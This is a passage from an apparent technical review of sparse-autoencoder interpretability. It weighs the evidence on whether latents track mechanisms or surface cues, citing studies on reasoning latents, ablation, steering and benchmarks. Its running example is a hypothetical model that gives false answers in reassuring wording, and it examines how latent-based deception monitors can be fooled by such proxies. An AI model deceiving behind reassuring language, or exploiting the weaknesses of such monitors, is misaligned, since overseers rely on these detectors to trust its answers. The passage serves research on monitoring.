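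The formula includes a feature's size and frequency but not its effect on the output. If later layers gave m twice the weight, its effect on the answer would double, but the activations would stay the same, and so would the value of a latent for m. A network could also represent m at half the size and double the weights applied to it. Its answers would not change, but in the example the mechanism would shrink from 2 to 1, and a latent for it would have no value. In a real case of this mismatch between size and effect, the small S component in the latent for "short" accounted for almost all of that latent's effect on the model's answer.

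The values matter most when latents are scarce. If the dictionary has room for both directions, including both gives the lowest loss, since even a value of 0.00005 is an improvement. If it doesn't, the best dictionary of perpendicular directions contains those with the highest values, and m gets a latent only if it ranks high enough among all the features in the text. Spare latents don't guarantee that training will find m. Most latents in Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE were inactive, yet it still lacked rarer concepts.

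### A stable cue and a varied behaviour

So far the mechanism has been a single direction that is weak or rare. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues study a behaviour with no fixed direction, namely reasoning, meaning the steps that a language model writes out before its final answer. Such text often contains stock words like "wait", but the words and the reasoning can each occur without the other. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the example "The route is blocked; let's return and try another", which revises a plan without using "wait", whereas "Please wait by the entrance" contains the word but no revision.

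Ma and colleagues write the activation on a piece of reasoning as

h = av + bg

Here v is the direction of the cue, which always has size a. The vector g stands for everything that differs between equally good ways of reasoning, such as phrasing and division into steps. It has independent Gaussian values along k − 1 other directions, each with variance 1/(k − 1), so its expected squared length is 1 for any k. All k directions are perpendicular to one another and already in the dictionary.

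Their loss uses the full squared error instead of half of it, so their penalty coefficient is twice the λ used here. After conversion, each latent's value is the size of its component minus λ, or zero if the component is smaller than λ. (Latents can be negative here, and the same rule then applies with the sign reversed.) The cue's latent therefore has the value a − λ. The variable part typically has a size of only b/√(k − 1) in any one direction, which falls below λ as the number of directions grows, even though the variable part's total size stays the same.

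Suppose a and b are both 1 and λ is 0.1. The cue keeps 0.9 of its size, which is 81% of its energy (its squared size). The variable part does much worse:

| Directions in the variable part | Typical size in each | Latents active on average | Energy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.2 | 15 | 42% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 32 | 15% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 18 | 1.2% |
| 900 | 0.033 | 2 | 0.04% |

With 900 directions, a component has to be three standard deviations from zero before its latent activates at all. The last column comes from an exact formula in the proof:

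2[(1 + u²)(1 − Φ(u)) − uφ(u)], with u = λ√(k − 1)/b

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of a standard normal variable, and u is the threshold in standard deviations. The theorem itself states a simpler upper bound, 2φ(u)/u, which is 48% for 100 directions and 0.3% for 900. The bound falls exponentially as directions are added.

A second theorem covers TopK, where the loss of energy is slower. If the code keeps the K largest components, the variable part retains at most a share

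K(2 log(2(k − 1)) + 2)/(k − 1)

of its energy. For 900 directions this is 9% with K = 5 but 76% with K = 40, so a TopK SAE with a typical budget could still represent much of the variation if it had few other features to represent. The cue is safe in either case. With 100 directions and a = b = 1, the chance that five or more of the variable components exceed it is negligible.

The theorems concern only the code, but the earlier formula extends the argument to learning. A latent lowers the loss on a token by half its squared value, so the energy the code keeps is exactly twice the reduction in the loss. With 100 variable directions, the cue's latent therefore lowers the loss about 540 times as much as a latent for any one of them, and with 900 directions, about 1.8 million times as much. An SAE with too few latents would lower its loss very little by learning such directions.

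### What does this imply for m?

The theorem compares a cue with the variation within a behaviour, not with what the behaviour's instances share. Suppose we add a third part to the activation, a mechanism of size 1 along its own fixed direction. The latent for this mechanism keeps 0.9 of the mechanism's size, the same fraction that the cue's latent keeps. In the running example, m is a single direction, so the theorem gives no reason to expect p to beat it. Only differences in size and frequency could favour p.

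The mathematics would be the same if v were the model's decision to revise its plan and g were the many wordings in which it might express that decision. The sparse code would then keep the process and lose the surface cue. Whether sparsity favours cues therefore depends on whether networks represent cues more uniformly than the processes behind them, which is an empirical question.

The Gaussian assumption also matters because it spreads each instance thinly over all the directions, so no dictionary could represent it with a few latents. If each piece of reasoning instead used only 4 of the 900 directions, each with size 0.5, the total energy would still be 1, but the code would keep 64% of it. That figure would be the same for 100 directions or 9,000. Real reasoning could plausibly look like this, drawing a few recognisable steps at a time from a large repertoire.

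*Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025), one of the papers that Ma and colleagues question, assumes that each elementary reasoning behaviour corresponds to a specific direction. If so, each behaviour is as stable and one-dimensional as any cue, and Ma and colleagues' theorem does not apply. They describe their model as a motivation for experiments, and the case against the reasoning latents rests mainly on those experiments.

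### Injecting the cue

Ma and colleagues tested 22 combinations of model, layer, dataset and ranking method, using six open models. For most combinations, they took 1,000 excerpts of written-out reasoning and 1,000 of ordinary web text, each 64 tokens long, and recorded every latent's highest activation in each excerpt. They ranked the latents by Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the within-group standard deviation, and kept the top 100 as candidates. Earlier studies had used similar contrasts to identify "reasoning features", but *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that such scores don't in general determine a latent's effect on the output.

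For each candidate latent, they found the tokens and short phrases that activated it most. They then inserted a few of these into ordinary text, for example three tokens at the start, and measured how much the latent's activation rose. They tried eight ways of inserting the text and used the strongest result.

In the 14 main configurations, the insertion raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the candidates, counting effects as small as a Cohen's d of 0.2. Large effects (0.8 or more) occurred for 23% to 66%. Sensitivity to single words varies a good deal between models and their SAEs. In the two Gemma 2 models, large effects occurred for only 1% to 8% of the candidates, and effects of any size for roughly half.

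Inserted words can also activate a latent that does more than detect words. A latent for revising a plan might reasonably respond to "wait", because the word is evidence that a revision is coming and the model's task is to predict what comes next. The injection test shows that a cue is enough to raise the activation, but it doesn't rule out that the latent also responds to other things.

The candidate "reasoning features" also separated the two kinds of text only weakly. In Gemma 3 4B, the 100 latents that Ma and colleagues ranked best at separating them were more active on the reasoning excerpt in only about two thirds of random pairs. The candidates also depended on the dataset. In the Gemma 3 models, the top 100 for difficult mathematics problems and the top 100 for general questions shared between 11 and 32 latents. Latents for reasoning in general should have appeared on both lists,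 so much of the contrast probably reflects the style of each dataset.

### Counterexamples written by a language model

Candidate latents that hardly responded to inserted words went through a harder test. Gemini 3 Pro, a language model from Google, generated a hypothesis about what each latent detects, based on the texts that activated it. As counterexamples, it then wrote texts without reasoning that were meant to activate the latent, and paraphrases of real reasoning that were meant not to. A text without reasoning counted as a success if the latent's activation rose above half its maximum on the reasoning texts, and a paraphrase counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search stopped after three successes of each kind or after ten rounds.

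In the main configurations, Ma and colleagues tested 248 candidates this way, and none passed. Gemini classified 236 of them as confounds with high confidence. About three quarters of the searches ended within two rounds, so most candidates failed without a long search for an unusual exception.

One latent in Gemma 3 4B that appeared to represent planning an answer also activated on "I first comprehensively stocked the break room with fresh coffee beans". According to Gemini's analysis, the latent responds to a first-person template with words such as "first", "next", "effectively" and "thoroughly", whether the writer is solving a problem or cleaning up. Another latent responded to sentences that begin with a purpose and continue with "first" and "need to", including directions for tourists going to a ruined temple.

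These false alarms are strong evidence about what the latents detect, but the paraphrases are less convincing. One original describes someone considering which areas of AI research have advanced. Its paraphrase, which opens with "Current trends in technology highlight Generative AI as a rapidly advancing field," keeps the conclusion but drops most of the deliberation, so even a latent that tracked deliberation should not activate on it. Other paraphrases keep the reasoning, such as one about subtracting stickers that removes only the first-person narration and leaves the calculation intact.

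Ma and colleagues deliberately set a high standard. A genuine reasoning latent must activate reliably on reasoning and much less on other text, stay inactive on phrases typical of reasoning when no reasoning is present, and remain stable when the wording changes but the logic doesn't. Perhaps few latents for any broad concept would pass a search designed to find failures. Running the same search on a classifier trained with labels would show how much of the failure is due to the SAE and how much to the standard.

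A latent can also fail because of absorption. Suppose a general latent for revising plans does not activate on algebra because a narrower latent represents those cases. An algebraic paraphrase will then count against the general latent, even though the two latents together cover the behaviour. Ma and colleagues accept that reasoning may be distributed over many latents or represented nonlinearly, and they limit their conclusion to single latents chosen by contrast.

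These tests measure when a latent is active, not what later layers do with its direction, so they don't establish whether it is a proxy in the strict sense. But they do undermine its label, because a monitor that treated the first-person template as a sign of reasoning would wrongly flag the coffee-bean example.

### A small steering study

Ma and colleagues intervened on the model only in a supplementary study of three latents in Gemma 3 12B. They added each latent's direction at twice its maximum activation while the model answered competition mathematics problems (AIME) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

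| | AIME accuracy | GPQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| Latent 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| Latent 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| Latent 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The paper's abstract describes these changes as minimal, but two of the latents reduced the GPQA score by 24 and 18 points. The resulting scores are both below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the steered model probably often failed to produce a usable answer. Steering that strong might have the same effect in any direction, and the study has no comparison with random directions. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether the three latents matter to reasoning.

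### The claims in dispute

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claims for reasoning latents in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*. They trained an SAE with 65,536 latents on DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason at length. To find candidates, they chose ten words that signal uncertainty, reflection or exploration, and scored each latent by how much of its activation fell within a few tokens of those words. The score favours latents that respond to many of the words over those that respond to one or two. They examined the 200 highest-scoring latents by hand and judged that 46 had activation patterns that fit reasoning.

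This method selects latents that respond to the cue, so a latent for hesitant language in general would score as high as one for actual doubt. Galichin and colleagues therefore also rely on a result from steering and another from comparing models.

They first steered with each of the 46 latents on 500 mathematics problems. Accuracy rose by at least half a point for 9 latents, changed little or fell by up to two points for 29, and fell by up to four points for 8. They then tested the best 9, plus one that shortened the reasoning, on three benchmarks. They report that seven of the ten gave consistent improvements. The largest was on AIME, from 53.3% to 66.7%.

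These gains are weak evidence that steering improves accuracy. The largest gain on AIME 2024 came from the best of ten latents and amounts to four more correct answers out of 30. Half a percentage point on 500 problems is two or three answers, and some of the 46 latents would exceed that by chance even if steering had no effect. The effect on length is more consistent, with one latent making the reasoning 14% to 21% longer on all three benchmarks. But longer reasoning doesn't explain the largest gain on AIME, because the latent that produced it made the reasoning slightly shorter.

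Ma and colleagues offer another explanation for such gains. Steering with a latent for "wait" makes the model write "wait" more often, and the word can prompt it to recheck its work, which it could already do. On this account, the latent influences the answer without representing the rechecking. This is plausible, but it makes cue and process harder to separate. A model that reasons in writing takes its own words as input, and Galichin and colleagues report ablation experiments in which the ten words themselves matter to its reasoning. The direction for "wait" would then be part of the mechanism that starts a revision, but not of the one that carries it out.

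The comparison of models is harder to explain by cues alone. Galichin and colleagues trained an SAE on the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, then fine-tuned the SAE on different combinations of model and text. They counted each of the 46 latents as present in a fine-tuned SAE if any latent in that SAE had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it.

| Model and text | Share of the 46 latents present |
|---|---|
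| Base model, ordinary text | 0% |
| Base model, reasoning text | 4% |
| Reasoning model, ordinary text | 0% |
| Reasoning model, reasoning text | 60% or 51%, depending on the order of fine-tuning |

If the latents only detected words such as "wait", an SAE trained on the base model's activations on text containing those words should have found them too. The 4% suggests that most of the latents depend on something the model acquired when it learned to reason. However, the last row has the same conditions under which the 46 latents were learned, so it would show the most agreement anyway. Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning may also have rotated the direction for a word without changing its role.

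Ma and colleagues used the same SAE but selected different latents because they ranked them by Cohen's d. Inserted words raised the activation of 77% of their candidates on one dataset and 59% on the other, and none of the 40 they tested further passed. Similar failures among the 46 are therefore likely, but nobody has yet reported running the same tests on them.

In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein ran two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, on school mathematics problems with and without worked examples in the prompt. They then copied 20 latent values at once from the run with examples into the run without. This raised the probability of the correct answer in the larger model but had no reliable effect in the smaller one. In the larger model, however, latents picked at random often helped more than those that differed most between the two runs, so ranking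 latents by that difference missed much of what was useful.

The experiment doesn't isolate reasoning, though. Only one prompt contained worked examples, and Chen and colleagues took the activations at the prompt's last token, before the model had written any steps of its own. The copied values could have conveyed the kind of answer the examples called for.

*Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) also starts with keywords, keeping only the latents that make keywords for a reasoning strategy more likely. This removes over 99% of the latents, and the rest are ranked by how well they control the strategy. The paper reports a 7-point gain in accuracy from redirecting models that had taken a wrong path. Because the ranking measures an effect on behaviour, the latents can be useful controls even if they work by prompting the model with a word.

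### Can a latent detect reasoning without the cue?

Wang and colleagues found that what an SAE reconstructs makes a large difference to what its latents detect. They trained SAEs of equal size on one layer of Qwen3.5-9B. Two reconstructed the activations of single tokens, as is usual, and another reconstructed the average activation over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens. For each kind of reasoning, they selected one latent from each SAE and fixed its threshold in advance. They then rewrote passages in which someone revises a plan, removing words such as "wait" but keeping the revision. The latent from the chunk-level SAE detected 66% of these passages, while the latents from the two token-level SAEs each detected under 5%.

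Computing a latent's value as an average over a chunk can reverse the advantage that a cue has on single tokens. In a chunk of 64 tokens, a cue of size 5 on one token averages only 0.08, while a state of size 2 that lasts for the whole chunk still averages 2. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) also changes the unit from a token to a whole reasoning step. It gives the decoder the preceding text, so the code needs to contain only what the step adds.

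The result for chunks means that the model's activations contain information about revising a plan beyond the words that usually signal it, and that a single latent can pick up much of that information. Missing information in the activations therefore does not fully explain the poor results for token-level SAEs. The chunk-level latent would still fail the standard that Ma and colleagues set, since it missed a third of the rewritten passages. Because Wang and colleagues measured detection, a latent that tracks the revision of a plan could also still be a proxy for whatever makes the model revise it.

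## Which tests separate a proxy from a direction the model uses?

Whether a latent is a proxy depends on what later layers do with its direction. Testing this requires changing the direction and observing the output, but much of the published evidence about latents comes from simpler tests. The table ranks the usual kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest and gives the expected results for the running example, where m makes the answers false and p carries the reassuring wording.

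| Evidence | Latent for p (proxy) | Latent for m (mechanism) |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | Reassuring phrases, mostly in deceptive answers | Deceptive answers |
| Cosine with the average difference between deceptive and honest activations | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Answers it sorts correctly | 95% | 92.5% |
| Ablation in a deceptive answer | Wording changes, answer stays false | Answer becomes true |
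| Steering in an honest answer | Wording changes, answer stays true | Answer becomes false |
| Varying wording and lying separately | Follows the wording | Follows the lie, and changing it changes the answer |

The first three tests hardly distinguish the two latents. Ablation and steering do, but their results are this clear only under conditions that often don't hold.

### Readable examples and good reconstructions

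The texts that activate a latent most can show a clear pattern even when training has had little influence on the latent's direction. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with some parts held at or near random values. In one baseline, the whole dictionary stayed random. In another, called soft-frozen, each dictionary direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. One language model described each latent from its top texts, and another used the description to predict where the latent would activate. The predictions were 88% accurate for a soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE and 90% accurate for a fully trained one.

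Training can still put a good deal of a feature into each soft-frozen latent, so the latent's direction is only partly random. For example, if r is a latent's random starting direction and f is a feature direction perpendicular to it, then 0.8r + 0.6f satisfies the constraint and has a cosine of 0.6 with f. A third baseline, which kept the encoder weights random, did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 70%. Latents therefore seem to need some learning to be readable, but they can be readable without the right directions.

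Steering can also contradict a label based on the texts that activate a latent most strongly. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) studied latents for which these texts were an AI's disclaimers about itself. Steering with those latents produced a contemplative voice in one model and a collective "we" in another.

Good reconstruction is also weak evidence, as the toy models of feature hedging showed. Korznikov and colleagues built synthetic activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and trained four SAE designs on them with the correct width and L0. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three found only 7–9% of the true features, and TopK found 43%. Nearly all the features they found were among the most common, so they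 would probably have missed a rare m.

This test is severe, because a lasso with the true dictionary could handle only about 6 active directions at this size under Dossal and colleagues' average-case limit. The percentages therefore don't carry over to language models, and TopK's advantage may not either. TopK found 99.9% of the features when all were equally common, but on Gemma 2 2B its frozen versions again came close to the trained one.

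### Cosine match

Comparing a latent's direction with a reference direction is less exact than it looks, because in a real model the reference has to come from data. A common choice is the average activation on deceptive answers minus the average on honest ones. Suppose m is present in every deceptive answer and no honest one, while p is present at the same strength in 95% of deceptive answers and 5% of honest ones. The difference is then m + 0.9p, which has a cosine of 0.74 with m and 0.67 with p. Because the reference includes the proxy, a latent for p matches it almost as well as a latent for m.

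A latent's high cosine similarity to a feature's true direction doesn't guarantee that the latent activates for that feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026), a small study by one independent author, tested this in a toy network that represents 22 features in 8 dimensions. Bal trained TopK SAEs on the network, paired each feature with the latent closest to it in direction, and presented each feature alone. In a good SAE, the matched latent never activated for 2 of the 22 features (9%), although both matches had a cosine above 0.999. In a deliberately degraded SAE, the matched latent never activated for 17 features (77%).

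The abstract describes the 77% as features that passed a cosine bar of 0.90, but on average only about 11% of the features passed that bar in SAEs with the degraded settings. Most of the 17 were therefore poor matches to begin with. When Bal retrained the SAEs in a more controlled computing environment, 18 of the 22 features passed the bar in the degraded SAE, and 3 of those 18 (17%) had latents that never activated. The good SAE again had 2 of 22. On GPT-2 Small, with averages as references and a bar of only 0.5, 7 of 83 concepts had a matching latent, and one of those latents never activated. These rates vary too much to apply elsewhere.

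The cause is clearer than the rate. The toy network stored some features as pairs of opposite directions. Cosine matching ignores the sign, so a single latent counts as the match for both members of a pair. But the latent's value can't be negative, so it activates for only one of them. If the other member were m, a monitor on this latent would always read zero, and ablating it would change nothing. Steering with a negative value would still work, and in one such pair it moved the intended feature 310 times as much as the average other feature.

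Researchers can catch this failure with little compute by running the encoder on texts that contain the feature and checking whether the latent activates at all.

### Correlation with labels

Correlation with labels takes the encoder's behaviour into account, but it can favour the proxy, as the 95% and 92.5% in the table show. One remedy is to collect data in which cue and mechanism are less correlated. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how much correlation between concepts different methods can tolerate. They generated sentences labelled for four concepts (voice, tense, sentiment and domain) and controlled how often values of two concepts, such as positive sentiment and the science domain, occurred together. They trained SAEs and probes on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, and measured how well the best latent for each concept correlated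 with that concept's label.

Most methods got worse once the correlation between the concepts exceeded 0.5, including the probes, which were trained on labels and did best overall. One contrastive design, the sparse shift autoencoder, performed well until the correlation reached 1. In the running example, the correlation between reassuring wording and deception is 0.9, well above the level at which most methods got worse.

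Mueller and colleagues also found that most latents were related to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many latents. A probe kept improving noticeably as it was given more latents, up to at least ten. The latents looked well disentangled by the usual measures, which makes their behaviour under steering more surprising.

With enough latents, some will correlate with a label by chance. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, the best single latent from an entirely random dictionary classified text with 69% accuracy, compared with 72% for a trained SAE and 50% for guessing. The 3-point gap between the two dictionaries is within the variation between training runs.

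More data of the same kind may not help separate a proxy from a direction the model uses. Suppose two features, m and p, have equal strength in every sampled text. Three networks that output m, p and 3m − 2p respectively would then behave identically on the sample, so every correlational score would be the same for all three. But raising p by 1 while holding m fixed would change their outputs by 0, 1 and −2. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if an intervention moves the activations in a direction in which they don't vary across the sampled texts, no score computed from those texts can determine even the sign of the effect without further assumptions about the network.

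### Ablation

Ablation tests whether the model's behaviour depends on a direction. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) found latents that seemed to track relevant properties of the input but failed this test. They trained two-block transformers on artificial languages, then trained SAEs on the first block's output. In a language of arithmetic expressions, one latent was active exactly when the sequence needed one more expression to be complete.

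They fixed this latent at zero, at its maximum and at minus its maximum, and let the model continue. If the model used the latent to count, a high value should have made it stop after one more expression. Instead, the model still wrote the correct number of expressions, whether a sequence needed one, two, four or eight more. Changing a latent for adjectives in a simplified English also had almost no effect on the output.

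The network must track the count somehow, since over 99% of the sequences it generated were valid. The latent contains accurate information about the count, but changing it doesn't affect the model's output. Unless the model used another copy of the count after the change, this latent is a proxy in the strict sense, even though its label is correct.

Ablating every latent in a large SAE takes a lot of computation, so Guo and colleagues estimate the effect of each ablation from the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each coordinate of the activation changes. They multiply the gradient by the change the ablation would make to the activation. One backward pass per prompt is enough to make this prediction for any latent. In tests on four model-SAE pairs, the predicted effect had the correct sign for 91–97% of the single-latent ablations that had any effect.

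Predictions from a linear probe had the correct sign only 17–35% of the time, which is worse than guessing. This may be partly because a probe that reads only the last token predicts no change for a latent that is active only on earlier tokens. Guo and colleagues give an example in which Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that a correlational method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the one it ranked 23rd raised the probability from 35% to 40%. They chose this example after seeing the results, so it illustrates the problem but adds little evidence.

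Tests that remove a latent also need controls, because removing a very active one can damage the output in general. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) compares each candidate with latents that are active about equally often. It counts a latent as causal only if its effect is large enough, exceeds those of the controls and is specific to the concept.

### Steering

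Steering tests whether a direction can produce the behaviour. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (*SAEs Are Good for Steering*, 2025) separate latents that detect something in the input from latents that control the output. For each latent, they multiply its dictionary direction by the model's output weights to find the 20 tokens it promotes most directly. The input score is the share of the latent's most activating tokens that are among these 20. The output score measures how much strong steering raises the probability of one of them after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

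Of 6,800 latents sampled across all layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, few had both a high input score and a high output score. Latents in early layers mostly detected patterns in the input, those in late layers mostly controlled the output, and those in the middle scored low on both. For example, a latent in layer 8 was active on the word "primary" and had an output score near zero. Strong steering with it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of zero, but steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

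Arad and colleagues found that selecting latents by output score improves steering. In their own tests, selection raised the average steering score from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another. These gains are smaller than the two- to threefold improvement reported in their abstract, which compares the selected latents with scores from an earlier study.

A latent can have a low output score without being a proxy. The model clearly used the direction for "primary", but as information about the current word. In the running example, the proxy p might score higher than the mechanism m, because reassuring wording promotes particular tokens such as "honestly". The mechanism m makes the answer false, which takes different tokens for each question, so its score could be close to zero.

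Mueller and colleagues tested whether steering changes only the intended concept. For each concept, they used the gradient to choose the latent with the largest estimated effect, set it to five times its maximum, and measured all four concepts with probes on the final layer. Their selectivity score divides the change in the intended concept by the total change in the others. For ReLU and TopK SAEs it averaged 0.25 to 0.32, so the side effects typically totaled three or four times the intended effect. The best latents scored much higher, some above 1.

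The averages were about as low when the concepts in the training data were almost uncorrelated, so correlated data can't be the main cause. The latents may contain parts of several directions. The language model may also have learned that certain concepts go together, in which case even a perfect latent for one concept would affect the others. When Mueller and colleagues steered with two latents at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects. So latents can act without interfering with one another even when each one changes several concepts.

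*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) removed directions from probes if they predicted a concept but had little effect on the output. Median steering improved by 29%, while detection accuracy fell by only 3%, which suggests that a good detector can contain a lot of proxy information. The study also found that the directions that promote a concept vary considerably between contexts, so a failure to steer on one set of prompts doesn't rule out an effect on another.

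According to Joshi and colleagues, calling a direction an internal cause requires evidence beyond successful steering, for example that the direction works in new settings and combines predictably with the model's other computations.

### Why can ablation and steering mislead?

Ablation can miss a mechanism that has a backup. Suppose two directions, m₁ and m₂, both carry the decision to lie, each with strength 1, and later layers produce a false answer whenever the two strengths add up to more than 0.5. Removing only one direction leaves a total of 1, so the answer stays false and each direction looks like a proxy, even though removing both would make the answer true.

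Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a similar pattern with three nearly perpendicular latents. Suppressing any one of them left the model able to do unrelated control tasks, but suppressing all three at the same strength reduced its answers to placeholder text. Suppressing three perpendicular directions is a change about 1.7 times as large as suppressing one, so the effect should be compared with that of equally large changes along random directions, and their design includes this comparison. The result also shows that a joint test can find something more general than the behaviour of interest, because suppression can prevent lying by preventing any meaningful answer.

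Steering can also lead to the opposite error, by giving a proxy an effect it never has in normal use. Suppose a later neuron responds to m but also picks up a tenth of p's strength through interference, and activates only if its total input exceeds 1. In ordinary honest text, p has a strength of at most 3, so it adds at most 0.3 and the neuron stays off. Steering p to 15, five times its maximum, adds 1.5, which activates the neuron and may make the answer false. The experiment would suggest that p causes deception, even though honest reassurance never does.

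Kendiukhov (2026), in *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, tested steering at two strengths. Changing one input had lowered the model's brightness estimates, and Kendiukhov tried to restore them by adding a direction to the activations. At a strength fixed in advance, the chosen direction recovered 46% of the drop and a random direction of the same length recovered 5%. At twice that strength, the chosen direction recovered 89% and the random one 66%. Without the random control, the stronger intervention would have looked like better evidence that the model uses the chosen direction.

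Ablation can also produce activations that never occur naturally. If a latent is active on nearly every token, setting it to zero may damage the generated text so much that a judge no longer counts the text as deceptive. Replacing the latent's value with its average disrupts the model less.

It is hard to measure how often interventions push activations outside their normal range. Guo and colleagues report that steering changes lay almost entirely outside the directions in which their activations varied. But each group had at most eleven prompts, whose activations can vary in at most ten directions, so almost any change would have fallen outside them. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) predicts some side effects partly from simple statistics of a latent, although the useful statistics differ between models.

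### Changing the cue and the process separately

The strongest tests change the cue and the process one at a time. Token injection changes only the cue and doesn't test the latent's direction. A full test of the running example would remove p from one lie and m from another, then add each separately to an honest answer. It would use ordinary strengths, with random directions as controls. If m is the mechanism, removing or adding m will change the answer, but doing the same with p won't.

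The best case for SAEs comes from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2025), in which Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to predict profession from a language model's activations. Gender and profession always coincided in the training biographies, and the classifier learned to rely on gender. Marks and colleagues identified the latents that most affected the classifier, judged which of them were about gender, and removed those. The classifier then relied much more on profession, although it had not been given examples in which gender and profession did not coincide.

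The same method could stop a lie detector from relying on reassuring wording. It requires separate latents for the cue and the process, and someone who can recognise which latents are irrelevant. That is easier for gender in a profession classifier than for a subtle habit that accompanies deception. The method shows what the classifier uses, which may differ from what the language model uses to produce an answer.

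The spurious correlation removal benchmark automates this procedure. It deletes the latents most associated with the unwanted attribute and scores each SAE by how much of the classifier's bias this removes. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* tested the benchmark on SynthSAEBench. When the usual ten latents were deleted, 11 of 35 trained SAEs scored higher than a perfect SAE built from the true features. This may be because a perfect SAE needs only one latent for the unwanted attribute, so the other nine deletions remove other features.

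The benchmark ranked SAEs less accurately when more latents were deleted. The rank correlation between its scores and the accuracy of the SAEs' directions was 0.65 with ten deletions and −0.64 with 500, so with many deletions, SAEs with more accurate directions tended to score lower. Even with ten deletions, the correlation ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 depending on the synthetic model. On Gemma 2 2B, two of four SAEs also scored lower as their training progressed. These failures don't overturn the original demonstration, in which people chose the latents and checked the effect on the classifier directly.

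RAVEL, another benchmark, tests whether an edit can change one fact and leave others alone. For example, an edit to "Paris" should make the model place the city in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The test learns which latents to replace, so it evaluates a group of latents rather than a single one. Korznikov and colleagues found that on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE scored 0.73 and a trained one 0.72, while SAEs with entirely random dictionaries scored 0.55 to 0.59. On layer 19, every version scored about 0.5, so the test could hardly distinguish them.

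The abstract's statement that random baselines match trained SAEs is therefore too strong. Across the models and layers tested, trained SAEs did significantly better in 20 of 30 comparisons on this kind of editing and in 21 of 30 on classification with a single latent. The baselines are still useful, because if a random dictionary does nearly as well on a test, a good score is little evidence that the SAE has found directions the model uses.

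Kendiukhov's test on AION-1, an astronomy model, separates a cue from the evidence most cleanly. The model receives an image of a galaxy and a mask, which maps where a telescope survey's software detected an object. The two normally agree, so correlations can't show which one the model uses to estimate brightness. Kendiukhov moved the mask by 25 pixels and left the image unchanged. The brightness estimate changed by a median of 79%, while a comparable edit to an input that should not matter had almost no effect.

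A displaced mask is an unusual input, so Kendiukhov also substituted real masks from other galaxies. The median estimate still fell by about 27%. The mask is therefore part of the mechanism in this model, even though a person would call the mask a cue and consider the light in the image the real evidence. These experiments change the input, so the model computes its own activations and the researcher doesn't have to choose a latent or a steering strength.

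Once such an experiment has established what the model uses, it can serve as a standard for testing SAEs. Kendiukhov trained 15 SAEs with different widths, sparsity levels and random seeds, and measured how much steering with each one repaired the damage from a wrong mask. They repaired between 26% and 75% of it, and changing only the seed moved the result by up to 18 percentage points. Thirteen did worse than steering with the difference between average activations with correct and displaced masks, and reconstruction quality did not predict which SAEs would work.

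## Can a different objective or different data favour the mechanism?

The reconstruction loss doesn't measure how later layers use a direction, so one option is to include the model's output in the objective. Researchers have also tried modelling what a layer computes, changing the data, and working without a learned dictionary.

### Rewarding the effect on the output

In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) replace the squared error with a comparison of outputs. They put the SAE's reconstruction in place of the original activation, run the remaining layers, and use KL divergence to measure how far the next-token probabilities move. Training minimises this divergence plus the usual sparsity penalty, with the language model frozen. Reconstructing a direction that has no effect on the output therefore does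 not lower the loss, however large the direction is.

They compared three SAEs on layer 6 of GPT-2 Small that damage the model's predictions by similar amounts:

| What training tries to match | L0 | Latents in use | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at layer 6 | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

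The ordinary SAE needs more than twice as many active latents as the end-to-end SAE to preserve the same predictions, which means much of what it represents has little effect on those predictions.

However, the reconstruction from the SAE in the second row leads to activations in later layers that differ greatly from the original ones, even though the final predictions are similar. If some direction u that never occurs in real text would also make later layers give a false answer, an SAE could write u instead of m without changing the KL divergence. Braun and colleagues also found that this SAE's features were not robust across random seeds. The third version reduces the risk of writing u by also matching the activations at every later layer, which brings them much closer to the original ones. Training on outputs took 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training.

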